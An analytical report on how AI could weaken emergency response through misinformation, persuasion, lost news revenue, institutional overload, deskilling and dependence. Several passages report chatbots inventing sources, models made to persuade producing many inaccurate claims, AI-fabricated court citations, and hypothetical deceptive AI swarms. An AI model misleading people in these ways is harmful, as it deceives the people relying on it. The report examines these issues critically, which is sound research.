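NPR's test may not show much about how chatbots perform in emergencies, because NewsGuard had already fact-checked every false story in it. The test took place in mid-July 2026 and covered stories that had appeared since the previous December. In June, for example, Russia shelled a historic monastery in Kyiv, and Kremlin-aligned accounts blamed Ukraine. When NPR and NewsGuard asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, every chatbot rejected the premise. On the night of the shelling, a chatbot would have had far fewer reliable reports to draw on.

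Fact-checks seem to make AI models much better at rejecting false stories. Abu-Fadel describes a study by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers, in which models rejected 93 percent of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76 percent of those that none had. The failure rate was more than three times as high without a fact-check, though other differences between the stories could explain part of this gap. But NPR reports that Wack's work also found AI tools make more errors when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce, as they generally are in the first hours of a disaster.

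During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, many people used chatbots to follow events and check images. The Digital Forensic Research Lab, which investigates online falsehoods, examined the chatbot Grok's performance in the first days of the war and found serious weaknesses in its accuracy and consistency. A chatbot could not phone an airline to ask about a suspicious flight, as a reporter would, so it depended on somebody else having checked and published the answer.

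Companies can limit this problem by withholding answers. According to the Reuters Institute, Google restricts its AI summaries for breaking news and shows original reporting instead. Chatbots have moved the other way, from declining nearly a third of NewsGuard's questions to answering them all. They add warnings, but someone deciding whether to leave home may not read far enough to see them. When NPR asked about a false story concerning Ukrainian soldiers in France, Meta's chatbot attributed it to a magazine that had never published it and didn't say until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

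Translation is probably the clearest benefit of AI in an emergency. About a third of people who use chatbots for news give translation as one of their reasons. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher quoted by NPR, found that chatbots could retrieve a correction that existed only in Turkish. An immigrant who can't read the local language could get instructions within minutes that would once have taken a day to reach her or never reached her.

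The benefit may depend on the language, though. According to NewsGuard, when researchers asked DeepSeek in Mandarin how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, the chatbot said more than a third of the population had, and cited Russian state media. When NPR tested ChatGPT with a question in English about such a petition, it said the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. These were different chatbots, so language may not explain the difference. But NPR also cites a study in *Nature* in which models described China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English.

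All this evidence concerns what chatbots write and what people see. False information would harm the response if it changed what people did, for example if residents stayed in a burning district because a chatbot said the road was closed, or rescuers searched an undamaged street because of a fake photograph. Neither the Grok investigation nor NPR's test measured such decisions. In a fire, errors could spread widely and still change little, because people nearby can also see the smoke, hear the sirens and call their neighbours. The danger is greater with a new virus or a radiation leak, which people can't see.

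Poor performance in the first hours clearly meets the second condition, but it is less clear whether it meets the others. Better models may learn to indicate when facts are not yet known, but no model can supply facts that nobody has gathered.

### When people dismiss real evidence as fake

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage dishonest people gain from the existence of convincing fakes. A politician caught on video can say that AI made the video, and some people will believe him. Defendants can make the same claim. According to Wikipedia's article *Liar's dividend*, a lawyer for Guy Reffitt, who was accused of bringing a handgun to the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, argued that the evidence might be AI-generated.

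In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants were told about real political scandals and then shown hypothetical responses in which the politician called the story fake. Some responses stressed that nobody could know what was true, and others rallied supporters against the politician's opponents. Both kinds raised support for the politician among people of different parties. They worked when the scandal was reported in writing but largely failed when it was shown on video, and they did not reduce general trust in the media.

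A later experiment suggests that video may no longer be such good protection. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed people a video of a potentially scandalous incident, followed by either an apology from the politician or a false claim that the video was a deepfake (a realistic fake made with AI). People who saw the false claim rated the politician's leadership ability higher than those who saw the apology. But the apology may have lowered ratings because it admitted guilt. The experiment shows that falsely calling a video a deepfake can leave a politician with better ratings than apologising, but it doesn't directly show that people doubted the video.

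AI-generated videos can lead people to doubt real footage, even when no one has lied about it. During the Iran war of 2026, such videos were so common that people mistook a genuine video from Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, for a fake, according to Wikipedia, citing the *New York Times*. In March, the newspaper ran a headline about Netanyahu posting a "proof of life" video. The source does not report that the confusion affected how Israel conducted the war. But the same doubt about a video telling people to evacuate would delay them when they had little time to spare.

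The liar's dividend could hamper learning after a disaster. If a leaked memo shows that a mayor ignored a flood warning, the mayor can call it a fabrication, and the experiments suggest that this would work better against a memo than against a recording. Voters might then keep the official whose mistakes made the flood worse. This effect could last, since convincing fakes will persist. But the experiments measured support for politicians, so they don't show how many people would ignore a warning siren or a text message. The liar's dividend is therefore a plausible press, but there is no direct evidence that it weakens emergency response. The finding that trust in the media held up is a reason to doubt the broadest worry, that people will stop believing anything.

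### Persuasion and invented people

In the largest experiments on AI persuasion, a single conversation changed people's views considerably. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a model instructed to change their minds. On average, they moved 9.4 points further toward the model's position than people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimated that a model with the most persuasive combination of training and instructions would move participants 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed 26.5 points.

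Using personal information about the user added less than one point to the persuasive effect. Filling the conversation with facts, or claims that looked like facts, helped most. Instructing models to emphasise information raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points but made them less accurate. For instance, 78 percent of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate under other instructions, but 62 percent were accurate when it was told to emphasise information. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

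The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason the persuasion worked. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. A health agency, for example, could therefore expect to change some minds about a vaccine with a chatbot that gives only accurate facts.

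Small, cheap models can be persuasive too. In one method, a small open model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one it predicted would be most convincing. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 to 9 points, matching that of a version of GPT-4o many times its size. Controlling only the largest models would therefore not work as a way to limit persuasion.

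One month after the conversations, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained, or about 3.7 points of an average effect of 9.4. If a tenth of the population had one such conversation, all pushing the same way, average opinion would be about 0.4 points different a month later. That could matter in a very close election, but it would hardly change how a country handles an epidemic. This estimate may be too high, because the participants were paid and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have such a conversation outside an experiment.

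Fake videos of politicians may have an even shorter effect. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports a two-country experiment in which such videos lowered viewers' opinion of the politicians even when viewers realised they were fake. Fact-checks made people less likely to believe the videos but did not repair the reputations. Most of the ill feeling had nevertheless gone by the end of the week.

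A single fading message does not meet the first condition, but an attacker could keep sending new ones. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that groups of AI agents could imitate human social behaviour and adapt to it as they manipulate people. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on African countries, defines such a swarm as a group of agents that keep partly stable identities, share information, change their behaviour in response to events, and pursue a common goal with some independence from their operators. An ordinary botnet doesn't meet this definition because it only automates accounts. Many campaigns that use elaborate invented people don't meet it either, because human operators still direct most of what those people appear to do.

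An AI swarm could join a town's online groups years before an emergency and earn its neighbours' confidence, then tell them during a flood that the evacuation order was a trick. The same attacker would have planned both the press and the pulse. But *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* concludes that although the components are emerging, nobody has shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use. For now, this kind of press is a threat to prepare for that nobody has yet observed.

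### Fewer visitors for the sources

AI answers draw on reporting that publishers pay for. If people read the answer and never visit the source, the publisher loses advertising revenue and eventually reporters, and this damage could last longer than any particular chatbot.

The loss of visits is well established, though its size varies a great deal. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used the fact that Google introduced its summaries in the United States in May 2024 but not in the European Union until 2025. They compared monthly visits from search engines to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German and French. After the introduction, English traffic fell by 5.5 percent relative to German and 4.8 percent relative to French, or about 100 million visits a month. (An earlier version of their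 paper, which Xu and colleagues cite, put the fall at about 15 percent.)

Only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's readers are in the United States. If they accounted for the entire loss, their visits from search fell by 12 to 14 percent. The data also end in December 2024, and Google has since shown summaries in many more places.

The effect is larger for individual searches. Xu and colleagues cite a field experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which AI summaries cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38 percent without making users more satisfied. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used people's browsing records and found that users clicked on a source cited in a summary in about 1 percent of visits.

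It is harder to show that lost visits have led to lost journalism. Publishers in one survey reported a median fall of 10 percent in visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025, compared with a year before, but the survey can't separate the effect of AI from other changes. The music site Stereogum blamed Google's summaries for the loss of 70 percent of its advertising revenue, and a travel blog closed after losing 90 percent of its traffic. Neither site was likely to be anyone's main source of information during a crisis such as a flood. Local newspapers were also closing long before chatbots existed.

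Some sites gain from AI summaries. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan mention a study that found an increase in discussion on Reddit, which the summaries often cite. They also point out that Spanish publishers lost visits when Google News closed in Spain, so an intermediary can help the sites it draws on. But Google News sent readers to an article, while an AI summary can give them what they need without one.

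Readers may also behave differently in an emergency than on an ordinary day. Google still shows original reporting for breaking news, so newspapers may keep most of their readers during an emergency such as a fire. But a newspaper pays its reporters with revenue from the whole year's traffic, including visits to recipes and film reviews. It could lose that revenue and close before the emergency happens.

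### Trust in the news

People who distrust the news or the government may ignore accurate warnings, and a later section examines whether this raised deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Reuters Institute reports that only 37 percent of people trust most news most of the time, and only 20 percent trust news from chatbots. Trust in chatbot news is 44 percent among people who use chatbots for news and 17 percent among those who don't. Using chatbots for news may build trust in them, or people who already trust them may be more likely to use them.

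These figures don't show that AI has reduced trust in news, which was already low before chatbots existed. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would need a comparison like the one between English, German and French Wikipedia. They could survey similar populations that encountered AI at different times, using the same questions before and after. A decline in trust over time would not be enough evidence, and neither would people's own reports of whether AI has made them more suspicious.

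Chatbots may even help people judge information in a crisis. A third of those who use them for news have asked one to assess how reliable a source is, and this use ranks high in Turkey and Hong Kong, where the press is less free. When a government lies in an emergency, a chatbot trained on foreign reporting could give people more accurate information than the domestic news.

### Which effects amount to a press

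The loss of visitors to news sites comes closest to meeting all three conditions. Publishers can't quickly rebuild a newsroom once its reporters have left, and AI companies have little immediate reason to send readers back. Better chatbots don't offset the damage, since they reduce the need to visit a source even further.

It also worsens the weakness in the first hours of an emergency. Suppose the town with the chemical plant has one newspaper, which loses enough revenue over ten years to close. On an ordinary day, residents ask a chatbot about the council's plans and get a decent answer drawn from official documents. On the night of the fire, no reporter goes to the gate, so the chatbot has only rumours and the company's press release. The chatbot's scores on accuracy tests could have improved steadily throughout those ten years.

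The evidence for this sequence is uneven. For the fall in clicks, it is about as strong as evidence gets in social science, and there is fair evidence that chatbots do worse when reliable sources are scarce. But only scattered cases connect the fall in clicks to closures, and none of the studies above followed the whole sequence into a real emergency. A town could also avoid this sequence if its fire service published good information directly, in a form that chatbots could find and translate within minutes.

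The liar's dividend and AI swarms could become presses, but we don't yet have evidence on how the liar's dividend works in emergencies or that AI swarms are widely used. One-off persuasion and fake videos lose their effect too quickly to count as presses unless someone keeps repeating them. The findings make a press on information plausible, though it is probably modest so far and strongest in places that already had few reporters.

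## How AI affects institutions and human skills

On the night of the chemical fire, accurate news about the smoke is of little use unless someone decides to evacuate the district and enough people know how to do it. A well-informed society can still respond badly if its officials are swamped with other work, its professionals are out of practice, or the system it relies on has just failed. AI can contribute to all of these problems, but it can also make institutions much more capable.

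### Cheap to write, slow to review

Moderators, judges and officials spend much of their time reading what other people send them, and the effort of writing used to limit how much arrived. The website arXiv, where scientists post papers before formal peer review, is losing that protection. According to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, the number of papers it received in a month more than doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

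Volunteers check each paper before it appears on arXiv. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames a fairly small share of authors for submitting many low-quality papers, which can delay everyone else's by days or weeks (Gault, 2026). arXiv had already tightened its rules several times within a year. It stopped accepting computer science reviews and position papers that had not passed peer review, required new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, and announced one-year bans for people who submit AI-written junk. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each author to two submissions a month, which Boboris calls a stopgap.

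October nevertheless set another record, with 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1 percent, and the cap may have slowed the growth. But if a few prolific authors had produced most of the surge, the cap should have reduced the total noticeably. AI has probably made many authors somewhat faster, which a per-author cap does little to limit.

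Some of the extra papers are good. In a blog post against the cap, Avasthi (2026) argues that researchers who use AI can now get from a question to a result in days instead of months. Under the cap, how much science enters the record depends on how much time the moderators have. This complaint is fair, but it also describes the problem, which is that AI has increased how much scientists can write more than how much moderators can check.

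An institution with little spare capacity copes badly with a sudden increase in work. Suppose moderators can screen 1,000 papers a week and normally receive 800. An epidemic begins, and researchers send in an extra 2,000 papers about the virus. The moderators can screen 200 extra papers a week, so they clear the backlog in ten weeks. If AI had already raised the normal number to 950, the same backlog would take forty weeks. The moderators would have kept up before the epidemic in both cases, so nobody would have seen much difference. They could screen the papers about the virus first, but AI makes it easy to write worthless papers on whatever is in the news.

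Courts face a smaller version of the same problem. In 2023 a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Courts around the world have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material, according to a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin and cited in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee had counted 76 confirmed or suspected cases by early September 2026 (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and 100 eight weeks later (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Part of that increase may come from judges and lawyers looking harder. Most of the people responsible were representing themselves, but professionals make the same mistake. A senior crown prosecutor cited a non-existent case in the High Court,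 apparently after an internet search returned an AI answer, according to a *Guardian* report quoted in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026).

Two thousand decisions are few compared with the number courts issue every year. Invented cases are also easy to catch, because a computer can check whether a case exists. The Free Law Project, where Hicks works, offers free tools that do this. Hicks points out that AI also produces arguments that subtly hurt the client. Only someone who knows the law can catch those, so they take much more of a court's time.

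Public bodies that invite comments struggled with floods of text well before chatbots. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some websites. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that one college student had submitted 7.7 million of them. Two years later another student, Max Weiss, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a healthcare proposal in Idaho. They made up more than half of the comments it received, and people in a follow-up test could not tell them from human ones.

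Ordinary software is enough to flood an agency with comments, but AI can make them more varied. Officials can group a million near-identical letters and answer them once, but they would have to read a thousand different arguments one by one. Whether this weakens a society's response to emergencies depends on who reads them. If the health agency staff who would handle an outbreak spend the spring answering AI-written objections to a food-labelling rule, the agency has lost general response capacity, whereas if a separate office handles the comments, the agency has mostly lost money.

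### Losing a skill by not using it

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skills to AI comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland. Doctors use colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and from then on the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

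A drop of six percentage points is large enough to matter for patients, but the comparison between the two periods was not randomised, and other things had changed. The obvious explanation is that the doctors had got used to waiting for the marker and searched less carefully without it. They may also have been tired or rushed, because the centres did 1,382 examinations after the system arrived, counting those with AI, compared with 795 before. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than they used to achieve unaided, although randomised trials usually find that AI raises detection. This suggests that the workload or the mix of patients had also changed, though relying on the marker may have made the doctors less observant in every examination.

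Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may have picked up a bad habit that a few weeks without AI would fix. If so, the loss is too short-lived to count as a press. The study alone isn't enough to support a general claim that AI makes professionals worse at their jobs, but it is a good reason for hospitals elsewhere to run the same comparison, preferably over a longer period and with a steady workload.

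The damage could be more lasting for people who never learn the skill. Hicks cites a survey in which 96 percent of summer associates (law students working at a firm for the summer) used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier. Some law schools, including Berkeley's, have responded by barring AI from most coursework. A partner who spent ten years reading cases can often tell when an AI-written argument is wrong. If today's students skip those years, the firm's work will still look fine while the partner is there to check it, and the loss will show only after the partner retires.

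A skill that AI replaces still matters if people need it to notice the AI's mistakes, or if they would have to do the work themselves when the AI is unavailable. Some skills can be lost without harm. For example, few engineers can still use a slide rule, but this has not made bridges worse.

### When the old way of working is gone

The doctors in Poland could still do a colonoscopy without AI, but an organisation that has dismissed the staff or scrapped the equipment that a system replaced may not be able to operate without that system at all. Large computer failures give some idea of what happens when such a system fails, although most have not involved AI.

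On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Many doctors' surgeries in England lost access to their appointments and patient records, and went back to paper notes and handwritten prescriptions. The airline Delta had much more trouble, cancelling about 7,000 flights over several days, largely because its crew-scheduling software could not keep up with the changes. A doctor can still see patients one at a time with pen and paper, but office staff cannot work out by hand where thousands of pilots and cabin crew should be. Having a fallback therefore depends on the scale of the task as well as on whether anyone remembers the old method.

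Someone also has to be able to repair the system. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other companies, disrupted banking apps, messaging services and government websites for about fifteen hours. Amazon traced the fault to an automated program that left the network address of a database blank. The program could not correct its own error, so engineers had to fix it by hand. They understood the system well enough to do so, but engineers at a company that also relied on AI to understand its systems might not.

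In the spring of 2023, Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked in the country, which created something close to an experiment on losing access to AI. The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky first studied more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries, and found that the Italians' output fell by about half for two working days, then recovered as people found ways around the block. Their later analysis of more than 36,000 programmers found instead that less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. Neither result suggests deep dependence, but ChatGPT was only four months old at the time. Programmers now give AI far larger pieces of work, so the same block might do more harm today.

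A company that regrets replacing people can sometimes hire them back. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. The following year its chief executive admitted that quality had suffered, and the company began recruiting people again. It could do this because plenty of people still knew the job. Sobkowicz gives nuclear engineering as an example of a field where fewer people still knew the work. During the long pause in reactor construction between 1980 and 2010, few new engineers trained, and some of what the older ones knew had never been written down. If every company in an industry automates the same job at the same time, they will all have fewer people to hire back.

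### Does AI wear institutions down by design?

These cases all concern particular tasks. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) make the much broader claim that AI is "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as the courts, universities and the press. They use "institution" to mean the shared norms and values of a whole field, such as medicine, rather than an organisation such as a hospital. They think an institution lasts because people pass on knowledge, hold one another responsible, argue, and slowly change the rules. They claim that AI interferes with these activities even when people use it as its makers intend.

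Hartzog and Silbey describe three ways AI erodes institutions. First, it takes over work that requires judgement, so people lose expertise and spend their time correcting machine errors. Second, it shortens decision-making by removing steps where several people could each object to a proposal. Without those steps, an organisation becomes worse at noticing when its rules no longer fit the circumstances. Third, people who turn to AI instead of colleagues have fewer of the relationships that give them a common purpose and let them disagree in good faith.

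The second of these matters most in an emergency. An epidemiologist, a lawyer and someone who had worked in the affected district might once have reviewed a health agency's quarantine plan. Suppose AI now drafts the plan and one official signs it. The plan is ready two days sooner, which could save many lives, but nobody has mentioned that the district's only pharmacy is outside the cordon. Whether the agency has gained or lost depends on how often the reviewers' objections were useful. Hartzog and Silbey don't measure this, and some of the steps they want to protect probably only caused delay.

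Hartzog and Silbey acknowledge that some scholars think careful design could avoid the harm. Schmitz and Bryson, for example, would allow AI in a bureaucracy only if particular people remained accountable, staff could check that the system worked, and it did not undermine the organisation's legitimacy. Hartzog and Silbey reply that people under pressure to save money or finish quickly will weaken such rules. The disagreement about whether the harm is inevitable is mainly about whether these safeguards would last. Their prediction is plausible for many organisations, but aviation and medicine have kept expensive safety rules for decades despite similar pressure.

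Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that Hartzog and Silbey never say what they are comparing AI with. His reply, whose abstract appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, argues that they describe how courts and universities should work, when many work badly. For someone who can't afford a lawyer, the alternative to flawed advice from a chatbot is often no advice at all. Hartzog and Silbey concede that institutions have been fragile and ineffective for some time, but they think AI will make them worse.

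Perlman's question is essential for the claim that AI is a press. An institution affected by AI should be compared with what it would be like in the same year without AI, not with an ideal institution or its present state, because many institutions were already declining. The law professor Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, suspects that AI speeds up a decline that began earlier, and calls it "an accelerant, poured over a house that's already on fire". As evidence he cites a revolt at the *New York Times* in 2020, in which reporters demanded a say over the separate opinion section and the publisher gave way. Horwitz doesn't think this answers Hartzog and Silbey. He suggests that if the threat is severe and irreversible, it may call for precaution even when the usual weighing of harms and benefits would favour AI.

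The claim is also too broad. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, praised the paper in *How Generative AI is destroying society* but wanted the word "generative" in its title, because the criticism applies to current approaches, not to every possible kind of AI. Hartzog and Silbey's draft also explicitly includes facial recognition and content moderation. A system that writes a judge's reasons and one that spots tumours on a scan affect people very differently, so a single verdict on both is unlikely to be right. The paper is most useful as a list of things an institution could lose while its output stays the same or improves.

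### Science as a case of slow failure

Sobkowicz looks for that kind of loss in science, which by most visible measures is thriving. Researchers in science, technology and medicine publish about 3.5 million journal articles a year, and funding agencies judge nearly all the projects they fund successful. Sobkowicz thinks this success rate is a warning sign, because real exploration often fails, and the researcher, the university and the agency all benefit from reporting success. When researchers repeated published psychology studies, only 36 of 97 results held up. One analysis found that between 1945 and 2010, papers became about 90 percent less likely to push their fields in new directions, though critics dispute the measure it used.

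To explain how such damage could stay hidden and then end in sudden failure, Sobkowicz uses an equation from materials engineering. Let σ be the load on an intact beam and ω the share of its cross-section that has cracked. The part that is left then carries a load of σ/(1 − ω). People in an office are in the same position. If four of ten reviewers leave, each of the other six has to do 1.67 times as much work. The equation for the growth of the damage is

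dω/dt = C[σ/(1 − ω)]^ν

where C and ν are constants that depend on the material. Damage concentrates the load, and the concentrated load causes faster damage. If ν is 3, the beam has lost only 16 percent of its cross-section halfway through its life, and 44 percent when nine tenths of its life has passed. An inspector who projected the first half forward in a straight line would expect the beam to last about three times as long as it does.

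This differs from the press-pulse model because the beam eventually breaks under its normal load. Sobkowicz deliberately excludes wars, pandemics and other shocks. But a shock would temporarily raise σ, and the same increase has a greater effect on a beam that has already lost half its cross-section.

AI plays only a small part in this case. The psychology results date from 2015, and the data on the reported fall in originality end in 2010. Sobkowicz mostly blames competition for grants, the pressure to publish and the lack of money to repeat other people's studies, and treats AI as a newer pressure because people may ask a chatbot instead of an expert. The use of generative AI for information about science roughly doubled between 2023 and 2024, and people who understood it poorly were more likely to change their decisions to match its answers. But Sobkowicz considers it unsettled whether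 AI raises or lowers trust, and does not claim to know whether science is close to collapse or only under strain.

The flood of papers could give AI a larger role. Sobkowicz measures science's capacity to check itself as the share of published work that tests or corrects earlier results. If AI doubles the number of papers while the amount of checking stays the same, that share halves, even though none of the people who check results have left. AI can also do some of the checking. In mathematics, software can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, but no comparable test exists for whether a medical trial took place.

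Sobkowicz also gives a reason why a slow decline in science would matter in an emergency. Researchers who never make a breakthrough still train students, maintain instruments and understand what others discover. A country without them can't use knowledge produced elsewhere. In a pandemic, it could download the virus's genetic sequence on the first day but have nobody who knew how to use it.

### Where AI adds capacity

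AI has clearly improved institutions in some areas that matter in emergencies. AFP reported in November 2026 that the three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's hurricane model are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. That gives a coastal town an extra day to evacuate. The US National Hurricane Center ranks the model among its best tools.

Medical screening has improved as well. Gommers and colleagues reported in January 2026 on a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5 percent of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists without it. False alarms did not increase. Earlier results from the same trial showed that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44 percent, so it both improved the quality of the work and eased the overload. This is much stronger evidence than the Polish study because the trial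 assigned women to the two groups at random.

AI can also repair old software, a common weakness of banks and government departments. In July 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner described how AI, supervised by one engineer, moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another in eleven days. The project had about 535,000 lines of code. A department that has put off replacing an insecure system for twenty years might now be able to replace it before someone attacks it.

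Some of these gains create more dependence than others. The hurricane centre still has forecasters and its older models, so if the AI model failed tomorrow, forecasts would be about as good as they were a few years ago. A hospital that used the 44 percent saving to cut its radiology posts would have nobody to read the scans if the system failed, although screening can usually wait a few weeks. The software case is the most worrying. Reading 535,000 lines in eleven days would mean reading nearly 50,000 a day, so Sumner's engineer can't have read them all closely. People who maintain code produced at that speed may need AI to repair it.

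### Better on average, worse on the worst day

Depending on AI can be reasonable if it makes an institution more capable, but average performance can improve while the risk of disaster rises. For example, an emergency service might score 100 on some measure of how well it responds. AI raises the score to 120, but staff who have got used to AI would manage only 70 without it. If the AI is unavailable in one emergency out of ten, the average score rises to 115. But if any score below 80 means disaster, the service now fails in one emergency out of ten, when it used to get through them all.

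That one emergency in ten may also be the one where help matters most, since an attack or a power cut can both cause the emergency and disable the AI. Regular practice without AI could keep the lower score above 80, though it would take some staff time. In most years the practice would look like waste, so an organisation under pressure to save money will be tempted to cut it, along with the spare staff and the old equipment.

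It is hard to name an institution whose overall capacity AI has already reduced. The Polish centres come closest, since their doctors found fewer adenomas than before both with and without AI, but their heavier workload could explain the drop. arXiv delays some good papers by days or weeks, but it receives twice as many papers as it did two years ago, and some of the additional ones are useful. Courts have coped with invented citations so far. Capacity has increased in hurricane forecasting and breast screening.

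This evidence is reassuring about ordinary conditions but less so about emergencies. Researchers nearly always measure the benefits of AI while it is working, but losing skills or fallbacks does most of its harm when AI isn't working.

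## Where the sudden shock could come from

A regional blackout can start in several ways. A solar storm may damage transformers, or criminals may use AI to break into the grid's control system. A utility that has let its experienced engineers go may mishandle a fault that they would have contained. Or the AI that balances supply and demand may fail when nobody on shift knows how to balance them by hand. The result is the same in each case, but AI's role differs, and so does the amount of risk that reversing the erosion would remove.

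Four kinds of shock matter here. Some are independent of AI, like the solar storm, a volcanic eruption or a natural pandemic. AI makes others more likely, such as cyberattacks, engineered pathogens and military escalation. The erosion can itself produce a shock, such as a market crash or unrest. Finally, a society that depends on AI can suddenly lose it. All the numbers in the table are invented, including the assumption that any shock becomes a catastrophe 5 percent of the time in a healthy society and 15 percent in a weakened one.

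| Kind of shock | Yearly chance without AI | Yearly chance with AI | Yearly risk of catastrophe | Share of risk due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of AI | 1% | 1% | rises from 0.05% to 0.15% | two thirds |
| Made likelier by AI | 1% | 2% | rises from 0.05% to 0.30% | five sixths |
| Produced by the erosion | 0 | 1% | rises from 0 to 0.15% | all |
| Sudden loss of AI | 0 | 1% | rises from 0 to 0.15% | all |

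A government can't prevent an eruption, so in the first row it can only repair the society. In the second row, it can either repair the society, which would cut the risk from 0.30 to 0.10 percent, or block the extra attacks, which would cut it to 0.15 percent. In the third row, repairing the erosion also prevents the shock.

An event can belong to more than one row. If a cyberattack sets off a market crash, an analyst who enters it in both rows and adds up the column will count the same disaster twice.

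### Shocks that would happen anyway

Natural hazards have the most defensible rate estimates, because there are records of past events. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used four centuries of epidemics to estimate the yearly chance of a pandemic as severe as the 1918 influenza. It varied between 0.3 and 1.9 percent over the period they studied, which implies a 6 to 32 percent chance of at least one such pandemic over twenty years. Cassidy and Mani (2022), writing in *Nature*, put the chance of an eruption about as large as Tambora's in 1815 at one in six this century, or about 4 percent over twenty years. Tambora's eruption ruined harvests in Europe and North America the following year. Asteroids a kilometre across hit the Earth roughly once in 500,000 years, so they hardly affect the total.

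A repeat of the 1918 influenza would not meet this report's threshold for a global catastrophe, which is the death of a tenth of humanity. The 1918 virus killed perhaps 50 million people, or about 3 percent of humanity, so a similar virus would have to kill more than three times that share. Weakened institutions would have to cause all of those additional deaths and also offset the lives that modern medicine would save. That is a demanding requirement, which suggests that natural shocks in weakened societies would usually cause very bad disasters that fall short of a global catastrophe.

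These rates can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, people who clear forests come into contact with new animal viruses, and air travel spreads those viruses quickly.

### Cyberattacks

Official warnings about cyberattacks became much more urgent during 2026. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand said that AI would transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026). They expected the hacking abilities of the most advanced restricted models to become widely available within the year, though CyberScoop noted that they cited no secret evidence. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, gave a similar warning, naming hospitals and water plants among the likely targets (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic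 issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Days later OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and it at first limited the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

Some of these companies sell the AI tools they recommend for defence, but government agencies with nothing to sell reached much the same conclusion. Their warnings are good evidence that severe attacks are becoming more frequent, but none of them estimated the rate, so they provide no number for the table.

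A weakness in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them, could expose many organisations at once, because banks, hospitals and governments use the same few methods. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in some of the methods that internet security relies on. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they were there from the start. They don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and which the US government wants everyone to adopt faster. Neither company sees an immediate threat to the public, but both have brought forward their own move to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

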